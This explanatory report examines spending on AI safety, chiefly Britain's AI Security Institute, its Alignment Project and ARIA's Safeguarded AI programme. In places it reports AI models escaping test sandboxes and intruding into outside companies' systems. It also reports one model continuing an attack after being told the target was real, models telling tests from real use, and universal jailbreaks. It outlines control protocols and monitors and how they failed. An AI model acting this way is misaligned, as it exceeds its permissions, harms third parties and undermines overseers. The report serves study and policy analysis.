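# Government and corporate spending on reducing the risks of advanced AI: programmes, aims and scale

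## What counts as spending on AI safety, and which risks it is meant to reduce

Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) safety is money, staff time or compute (the computing power needed to train, study and run AI models) spent with the stated aim of reducing serious harm from AI systems. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies all fund it. The most important of these companies are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Some of the money goes to academics who study how models behave, and some to civil servants who test models before release. The labs also spend some internally, on wages and compute for their own safety teams.

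Spending counts as AI safety spending here if that is its stated purpose, because outsiders can seldom check anything else. But under this test, a company that counts its spam filter as safety spending appears to spend more on safety than a rival that counts the same filter as customer service. The test also leaves out money a hospital spends replacing old computers to keep hackers out, even though this makes society safer from AI-assisted attacks.

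### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that attackers ran with the company's own models until its investigators detected and disrupted it. Biological weapons are a graver worry, though there are fewer documented cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

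Accidents are unintended harms caused by an AI system's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list documented cases, including a system that cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. Companies lose customers when their products make such mistakes, so they have a commercial reason to fix them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds a technical reason for giving accidents less attention: where there is no adversary, ordinary engineering practices such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. That may be too hopeful for hospitals or power grids. Bengio and colleagues find that no combination of methods yet makes AI reliable enough for such settings, and that AI agents, which act on their own, give people fewer chances to intervene.

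Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The closest examples so far date from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' computer systems during tests of hacking ability, without being told to attack those companies. OpenAI's models got past the barriers between them and the internet on their own. At Anthropic and Meta, a faulty set-up had left internet access open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports much the same of Google.

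None of these episodes meets the full definition, since every intrusion ended. Google's model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. OpenAI's staff had to intervene, and began stopping the test runs eight days after the models first ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". Bengio and colleagues, who wrote before the disclosures, reserved "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and judged that the systems of the time could not cause it.

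Lists of AI risks largely overlap but differ on some items, so a total for "AI safety" spending depends on whose list the spender follows. Bengio and colleagues class both accidents and loss of control as malfunctions, and also include systemic risks such as job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves job losses to a separate economic proposal and counts the automation of AI research as a catastrophic risk, on the grounds that it could amplify the others.

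### What the money buys

Most technical work to prevent loss of control is either alignment or AI control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the model may learn something that merely resembled the goal during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

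AI control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it is not aligned. Methods include tightly restricting what the system can access, using a second model to monitor it, and having a reliable way to shut both down. In the 2026 tests, better-aligned models would have left real companies alone even with an open internet connection, while better control would have kept the models offline or stopped them at the first suspicious step.

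Research grants pay for both kinds of work at universities and non-profit organisations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaker Manifund, reports that grants from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest foundation funder, range from $12,000 to $160 million. A grant buys researchers' time and some compute, and is meant to produce a method or a finding. The effect on risk is indirect, because a better way of aligning models helps only if the labs that train them adopt it.

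Governments test AI models before release to reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute does this work, and the government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Testers check whether a model can help with weapons, is skilled at hacking or shows signs of evading oversight. In one of the institute's own tests, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The labs had disclosed similar incidents. When investigators examined the case, the model continued the attack even after they told it that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test.

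Testing lowers the risk only if a company or regulator acts on the results, and some results are misleading. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Improving the tests is therefore also a research subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for assessing loss-of-control risk and for secure places to run evaluations.

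Frontier labs also do safety research in-house, where staff can study unreleased models and records that outsiders never see. Much of this spending is on compute and staff time. After its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of model activity for similar cases and used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case as severe. The investigation also showed a limit of in-house work, since the company's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

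Labs monitor models in use for misuse by customers and for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigated the espionage campaign, looks for misuse. To catch misbehaviour, labs run automated monitors over a model's actions and its "chain of thought", the written reasoning it generates as it works. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised significantly more compute for such monitors. In September 2026 six companies, including the four with testing incidents, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). More monitoring does not guarantee detection. When Anthropic ran new monitors over the records of its incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the worst case, because they misclassified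 the whole episode as a simulation on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour.

Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Anthropic recommends that governments guard against biological attack by having orders for synthetic genes screened, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. It also recommends hardening the software the internet runs on against hacking. Britain's planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab is another resilience measure. Unlike safety work inside AI labs, such measures also protect against models whose developers spend nothing on safety, and the biological ones help against natural epidemics. They do much less about loss of control, where Anthropic concedes that the agenda is "less developed" and offers early ideas such as infrastructure for shutting down runaway systems.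 Bengio and colleagues point out that software that finds security flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers.

### Why the sums are hard to compare

A commitment is money promised, and a disbursement is money paid out. The two can differ widely, so accurate accounts of the same funder can give very different figures. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit organisation with a large stake in OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to causes that include both AI resilience and curing diseases. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Manifund notes that the foundation had still not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

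Annual totals also depend on when a grant is counted. Coefficient Giving awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit group that works on AI control. Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded adds more than $70 million to that year's total, while spreading it over two years adds about $35 million to each. Figures for one funder in a single year can also differ depending on which grants they include. For Coefficient in 2025, Manifund counts $324.3 million in grants that the public database lists under its main AI fund, or $409 million if a second fund for catastrophic risks is included. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field.

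The face value of compute credits, which are prepaid rights to use a company's models or machines, may overstate what the company spends. In Project Glasswing, a 2026 scheme to secure widely used software, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its own models and $4 million in donations. Credits make up about 96 per cent of the $104 million maximum. Recipients cannot pay salaries with credits, and the company's cost of running the model may be well below the price it charges. Recipients may also never use the full $100 million.

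A recipient also reports the cash part of the same gift. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* splits the $4 million into $2.5 million that goes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which also supports freely available software. Anyone who adds givers' announcements to recipients' accounts will count the money twice. Manifund warns that some money repeats between the rows of its own table for this reason. This overlap is harder to remove with pooled funds. The Alignment Project, a British research fund of more than £27 million, names its backers but does not publish how much each gave.

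The hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes the model a better product. A lab could reasonably record the cost under safety or under capability research, the work that makes models more able. Reducing one risk can also affect others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of catastrophic misuse, because a system that people can direct reliably is also useful to people with bad aims. The paper accepts that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and it points to AI control and good governance as ways to contain the misuse that remains. If the argument is right, spending on alignment cannot simply be counted as reducing total risk.

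Honest figures for the same programme can differ widely. Suppose a ministry announces a four-year, £10 million programme, made up of £6 million in cash and £4 million in compute credits valued at list price. The ministry sends the cash in four equal yearly payments to a charity, which passes all of it on to research teams.

| Where the figure appears | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's press release | Cash and credits promised over four years | £10 million |
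| The ministry's accounts for the first year | Cash paid out in that year | £1.5 million |
| A survey that adds up what each funder gives | The whole programme, plus the £6 million that the charity passes on | £16 million |

Only the survey contains an error, and a reader who sees the total alone has no way of spotting it.

### Yardsticks for judging the sums

Whether £10 million is a lot depends partly on how likely the harm is. The gravest outcomes have no past record from which to calculate a rate, so estimates come from surveys of experts and from forecasters. Some estimates concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others concern smaller disasters, and an estimate for one kind of outcome cannot be used for another.

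Spending can also be compared with the amount that such a likelihood would justify. Economists compare a programme's cost with the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the fall in probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a programme lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents a thousand deaths on average. Multiplying that number by the value of a statistical life, the amount policymakers consider worth spending to prevent one expected death, gives the most the programme should cost if preventing deaths is its only benefit. The calculation needs an estimate of how much the money lowers the risk, and a high risk with no known remedy may justify less spending than a lower risk with a cheap remedy.

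Safety spending can also be compared with spending on AI as a whole. This gives a safety share, the part of a stated total that goes to safety, which means little unless the reader knows what the total covers. Anthropic, for instance, publishes safety's share of its compute, which may differ from safety's share of its wages or of its whole budget. Across the industry, hundreds of billions of dollars go to data centres, and many kinds of safety work need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does. A small share of the industry's spending is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless there is useful safety work that lacks money.

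## Britain's AI Security Institute and its research fund

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models and advises ministers on their risks. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment and AI control. In October 2026 it was promised another £120 million as part of a larger package that combined protection against AI with support for British industry.

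### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The taskforce was meant both to study their safety and to help Britain build and adopt them, so not all of the £100 million counts as safety spending. Safety soon became its main focus under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair that summer. In November 2023, around the time of the international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

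The body was called the AI Safety Institute for fifteen months, until Peter Kyle, who led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, and DSIT ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. DSIT's examples were all of misuse, but the institute kept its research on loss of control, and its published list of research areas still includes alignment, AI control and the ability of models to copy themselves or evade oversight.

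DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, a total of £240 million from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a 9 per cent cut in the annual budget before inflation, although DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations. DSIT warned that its actual spending might differ from these plans because it meant to move money between years and programmes. The same plans include £558 million for the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's standards of measurement, and almost £1.5 billion for the Met Office, the national weather service.

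The AI Security Institute says it employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. That figure is the value of machines the institute shares with other users, so it should not be added to the institute's budget.

The institute may find it harder to secure staff than computers, because the frontier labs want the same people. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT on his first day in office and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. But the move brought the institute closer to the centre of government. In September Jade Leung became its vice-chair, and she also advises the government's new AI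 Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Testing, research and advice

For a pre-release test, a company gives the institute access to a model that is not yet public. Testers measure the model's dangerous abilities and try to get past its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in May 2026 in which four experts tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm of their own. If testers get past the safeguards, the company can fix the weakness before criminals find it. The institute is not a regulator and cannot order the company to fix it.

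Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, gathered two years of such results. Testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they examined. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. The companies' spending on safeguards had evidently had some effect, but seven hours is still a small obstacle for a determined and skilled attacker.

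The same publication reported that models completed about half of the hacking tasks that the institute rates at apprentice level, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. By April 2026 the institute had to use much harder tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result does not show how the model would fare against a well-guarded company.

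Numbers like these give ministers a measure of risk that does not come from the companies selling the models. The institute publishes many of its testing tools, including a software framework called Inspect, so that other researchers can run and improve the same tests. Its own researchers also study ways to reduce the risks, such as methods for overseeing a model that may be misaligned.

The effect of its advice is harder to trace. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the institute would help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. He also promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover loss of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports. The institute's work may have prompted these plans, but the government might have made them anyway, because several AI companies had already admitted that their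 models had broken into outside systems.

### The Alignment Project

Before it started the Alignment Project, the institute gave small grants through schemes such as the £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project. The new fund was larger, with over £15 million at its launch on 30 July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). More backers then joined, and the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

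Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted over 800 applications. About one in thirteen succeeded, and the winners work in eight countries. The number of applications suggests that researchers would have used a larger fund, but it does not show how many of the rejected projects deserved money.

Sixteen organisations support the fund, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. They include the British, Canadian and Australian governments' AI institutes and two British public research funders. One of these funders, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also pays for the Safeguarded AI programme. Four supporters are companies with a direct commercial interest in advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Most of the others are charitable funders or investors. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

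Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. Researchers can also receive cloud computing and credits for commercial models, which let them run experiments that few universities could afford. The institute's alignment team advises them throughout a project. Separately, some private backers will invest in researchers who want to turn a method into a business.

The fund's research agenda asks two questions, which the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out:

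1. How can people prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them?
2. How can people design AI systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place?

The agenda covers two problems, AI control and alignment, and divides each into narrower questions for particular disciplines, running from the most theoretical to the most experimental. This is meant to attract people who have never worked on AI safety, such as a mathematician who can recognise a familiar kind of problem. Applicants may also propose work that the agenda does not mention.

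Two established methods, both older than the fund, are examples of research on these questions. To study control, researchers assume that a capable model is hostile and test whether they can still use it safely. One team has the model write useful software and try to slip in hidden flaws. A second team designs defences, such as having a weaker but more trusted model rate how suspicious each piece of work is and sending the few most suspicious pieces to a human. The researchers then measure how many flaws get through and how much the checks reduce the useful work done. The test is only as good as the attacking team, because a real hostile model might find tricks that the team did not.

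One hard problem in alignment is how to reward a model for honest answers when the people training it cannot tell whether an answer is true. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method called debate. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each side has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge needs to check only the step in dispute rather than the whole argument. Results from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how difficult problems are to solve, show that if both systems argue as well as possible, a judge can settle far harder questions this way than the judge could check alone.

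Real debaters do not play perfectly. A dishonest one may build an argument so tangled that its opponent can detect an error but not locate it. Theorists are therefore looking for rules under which an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. This work needs few chips but a lot of specialist time, which a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds can pay for.

It is too early to judge the fund by its results. The AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. That would leave at least a year without a second round, and researchers considering a move into alignment work have reason to care whether more money will follow.

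### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, the week before the Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced several AI measures. The sums below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Measure | Sum |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Tracking of diseases, and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
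| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| **Security measures** | **£415 million** |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60 million |
| Research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million |
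| Prize for useful applications of AI, starting with health | £15 million |
| **Other measures** | **£206 million** |

The two subtotals add up to £621 million. The government did not give that figure as the package's total, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes, and news organisations generally rounded it to £600 million.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The other £65 million of biological spending will pay for better disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures against the pathogens that most worry the government.

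The Cabinet Office says the lab has backing of up to £300 million, of which only a third is public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Credits are worth less than cash to the lab, which must also pay biologists, but they could still be useful because the lab is built around advanced models and will need to run them on a large scale. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also collaborate with the lab.

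The £130 million for cyber defence goes to two new projects. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, has described the second project, the National Cyber Shield, as a system that could find and repair software flaws at machine speed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. Of the Shield's £60 million, £25 million will go to British companies and researchers through a challenge fund.

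Earlier government pilots used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A separate monitoring service helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These results give some reason for optimism, but finding flaws is only part of the problem. Jarvis himself said that companies are most at risk because they neglect updates and basic precautions. James Mackay, who runs the security training company MetaCompliance, raised a related objection in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), that many attacks begin with human error.

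The institute's £120 million is for research, technical standards and testing new models. HM Treasury does not say how many years the money covers. It would raise the institute's funding from £60 million to £90 million a year if spread over the four years of the existing plan, or to £100 million a year if spread over three. Either increase would more than reverse the earlier cut. Most other items in the package also have no stated period, but the AI Economics Institute, which will study the effects of AI on jobs and growth, will receive its £23 million over three years.

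The Budget then increased the package to over £700 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The increase includes £60 million for an AI Pathfinder Fund, which supports the use of AI across government, and a larger sum for procurement. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It lists £154 million for cyber defence too, but some or all of that may repeat the £130 million announced earlier.

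Two-thirds of the money in the October announcement went to security, which suggests that ministers took the risks seriously. But most of this £415 million is for resilience, with £295 million going to biological and cyber defences. The institute, the only recipient that works directly on alignment and AI control, received £120 million, which also has to cover its work on misuse. The clearest spending on loss of control is the £40 million for the new unit, which is meant to deal with incidents once they have begun.

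Ministers could have chosen this division without considering a man-made epidemic more likely than a loss of control. Tracking diseases and developing vaccines are expensive, while a testing team mostly needs skilled people and compute. Resilience also suits a country whose most important AI suppliers are foreign, because it offers protection even if those suppliers are careless. It could also bring benefits that voters can see, even if the worst AI risks never materialise.

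HM Treasury justifies the safety spending partly on economic grounds. It argues that Britain will gain from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand the threats, and that managing the risks gives investors confidence. By that reasoning, the spending supports adoption, so it makes sense to announce it alongside a chip academy and a fund for robotics companies. The two halves of the package also overlap, since some of the £60 million for research and procurement will go to AI security and to assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as its maker claims. But techUK complains that the government's plan to build up an assurance industry still has no dedicated funding.

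The sums are small next to the industry's spending. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. That is about fifteen times the whole package.

### Dependence on AI companies

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it agrees. This weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Donald Trump's administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already declined, without explanation, to share the latest version of its Mythos model. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the withholding reported in late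 September was the company's second in a month.

The British government played down the dispute, saying that the institute continued to work closely with the United States and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. By 12 October the institute was again testing leading models before release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption was short, but it came soon after several companies' models had broken into outside systems. A larger British budget would not have prevented the interruption.

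A second form of dependence is financial. OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for the Alignment Project and have promised credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab. On the day it renamed the institute in 2025, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to promote economic growth through AI. People also move between the government and these companies. Leung and Irving used to work at OpenAI, and Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs. A government that wants investment, credits and early access from a company may hesitate to criticise it, and an official who might one day work there may hesitate too.

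The institute says that working closely with the companies gives it privileged insight into how they develop models and allows it to support their decisions about safety. Few people outside the companies have the skills to test these models, so a ban on hiring from the companies would leave the institute with weaker testers. The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project go to outside researchers, so they give the companies less influence over the institute than paying its testers' wages would.

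The institute made public the test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project, even though Anthropic was one of its partners and co-funders. This is some evidence of independence, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the institute has withheld other findings, because they do not see everything it tells companies in private.

A legal duty to submit models for testing would reduce the institute's reliance on goodwill, although Washington could still object. Narayan has said that the government will legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, replied that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She said that the proposed duty to report serious incidents was still under consideration and might apply only to operators of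 essential services that AI systems had harmed.

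## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme: paying for mathematical guarantees

Tests like those of the AI Security Institute can reveal dangers in an AI system but cannot prove it safe, because testers can try only a fraction of the situations it may meet. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder that also supports the Alignment Project, sought stronger assurance through Safeguarded AI, a programme to which it directed £59 million over four years (ARIA, 2024). The programme was built on the bet that an AI system can be given a quantified safety guarantee, meaning a proof that the chance of a specified harm stays below a stated figure. In 2025 and 2026 ARIA cancelled large parts of the original plan and turned the programme towards cyber security.

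### From model to certificate

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had already helped to define this research aim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

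*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original plan, proposed combining them in a "gatekeeper". Frontier models would help experts write the world model, which people would audit. The models would also search for proofs, and a small, simple program would check each one. Because a proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find, nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

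Balancing an electricity grid was one of Dalrymple's candidate applications. Suppose an AI system controls the batteries on a small grid, charging them when there is too much power and discharging them when there is too little. If supply and demand diverge, the frequency of the current drifts away from 50 hertz, and a large drift can cause a blackout.

Engineers first write the world model, a set of equations for how the frequency responds to a surplus or shortage, how fast the batteries can act, and how demand and wind vary. Where something is too hard to predict, such as how households will react to a price change, the model can give a range of possible behaviour, and the proof must then hold for everything in that range.

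The specification might require the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz for the next hour, with a chance of failure below one in 10,000. Dalrymple's sample specification has the same threshold but counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would not count.

The certificate could be a danger score, a formula that gives every state of the grid a number. The score is never negative and is at least one million whenever the frequency has left the permitted band. Suppose the grid starts the hour with a score of 20, and the checker confirms that from any permitted state the score rises by at most 0.02 a second on average. Over 3,600 seconds the average can rise by at most 72, to 92. Since each failure scores at least one million, a failure rate above 92 in a million would by itself push the average above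 92. The chance of failure is therefore at most 92 in a million, within the limit of 100 in a million.

The hard part is finding a score that works for a real grid with thousands of devices and a neural network in control. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, concedes that a conventional proof for such a system may be out of reach. Ammann suggests training a neural network to produce the certificate and using trusted software only to check it.

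A gatekeeper can also check actions one at a time. In a design that Dalrymple describes, engineers add a simple backup controller solely to return the grid to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier must confirm that the backup could very probably still do so afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. This design does not limit how complicated the AI can be, but the verifier has to be fast enough to keep up with it.

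### Who received the money

The sums below come from ARIA and from two Innovate UK Business Connect funding notices, *Safeguarded AI* (2024) and *ARIA* (2025). They are the amounts on offer, which may differ from what ARIA has paid out.

| Part of the original plan | Sum announced | Recipients | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: languages for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5 million for the first year | 22 projects | Continues within a larger tooling effort |
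| Software and interfaces for using those languages | £14.2 million | Three to six teams expected | Continues with a wider scope |
| Social and legal questions | No separate figure | Six teams | Continues |
| Machine learning | £18 million | One non-profit organisation, never chosen | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Applications | No separate figure | Nine teams in the first phase | First phase runs to completion; second phase dropped in favour of cyber security |

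The three published figures add up to £35.7 million, which leaves about £23 million for everything else.

Most of the theory projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page are at universities. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, because the programme needs a common language for very different systems. Models of a power grid and an epidemic, for instance, should be able to share parts. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies certificates in the same family as the danger score.

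Researchers at Oxford lead two of the nine application projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One, SAGEflex, is about coordinating flexible devices at the edge of the electricity grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that AI methods for this exist, but grid operators do not adopt them because the methods lack safety guarantees. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

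### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the previous four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so commercial models would probably soon have the skills that the £18 million was supposed to create. This made a dedicated team much less valuable to the programme, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody.

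ARIA then dropped the second round of applications in areas such as energy and transport. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than general-purpose chat. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

The revised plan also no longer includes the programme's largest ambition. Dalrymple had hoped that rival developers and governments would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers until the world had defences against rogue systems. He estimated from rough modelling that such a deal could hold if it was needed for less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Ammann judges that a timely international agreement has become less likely, and aims for resilience instead.

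ARIA now invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. An earlier call on the same subject closed in July 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

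This changes which risk the £59 million addresses. The original gatekeeper was a form of AI control, since it would have restricted what a powerful system could do. A verified firewall protects one target against any attacker, human or AI, but doesn't change the attacker's behaviour.

### When the model is wrong

A proof about a power grid applies only to the model of the grid. If the engineers' model omits the fact that some solar panels disconnect themselves during a disturbance, the grid can black out even though the proof is valid. The specification can also be wrong. For example, a controller could meet a requirement to keep the frequency steady by cutting off power to a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that it grows with the AI's ability, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises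 for it.

One of their replies is that the guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. This can greatly weaken the guarantee. If ε is one in a million per second, the chance that the grid model fails at some point during the hour is about 0.36 per cent, 36 times the risk that the specification allows. The engineers must also estimate ε themselves, because no proof can supply it.

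Another reply is that an AI could threaten humanity only by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They propose allowing for a range of behaviour, but if the range is very wide, few useful actions will pass the check.

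Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them in writing, so a regulator can challenge them. Operators can also watch for signs that the model no longer fits and switch to the backup controller, which works if the errors show up in the data before they do damage.

Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understand well and that are predictable in principle. This is sensible for a first demonstration, but it would make success on an electricity grid weak evidence that the approach works for general-purpose assistants. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the world.

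### What AI-written proofs have changed

The main practical obstacle to mathematical guarantees about software used to be the amount of expert work they required. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. That is half a day of expert work for each line of code.

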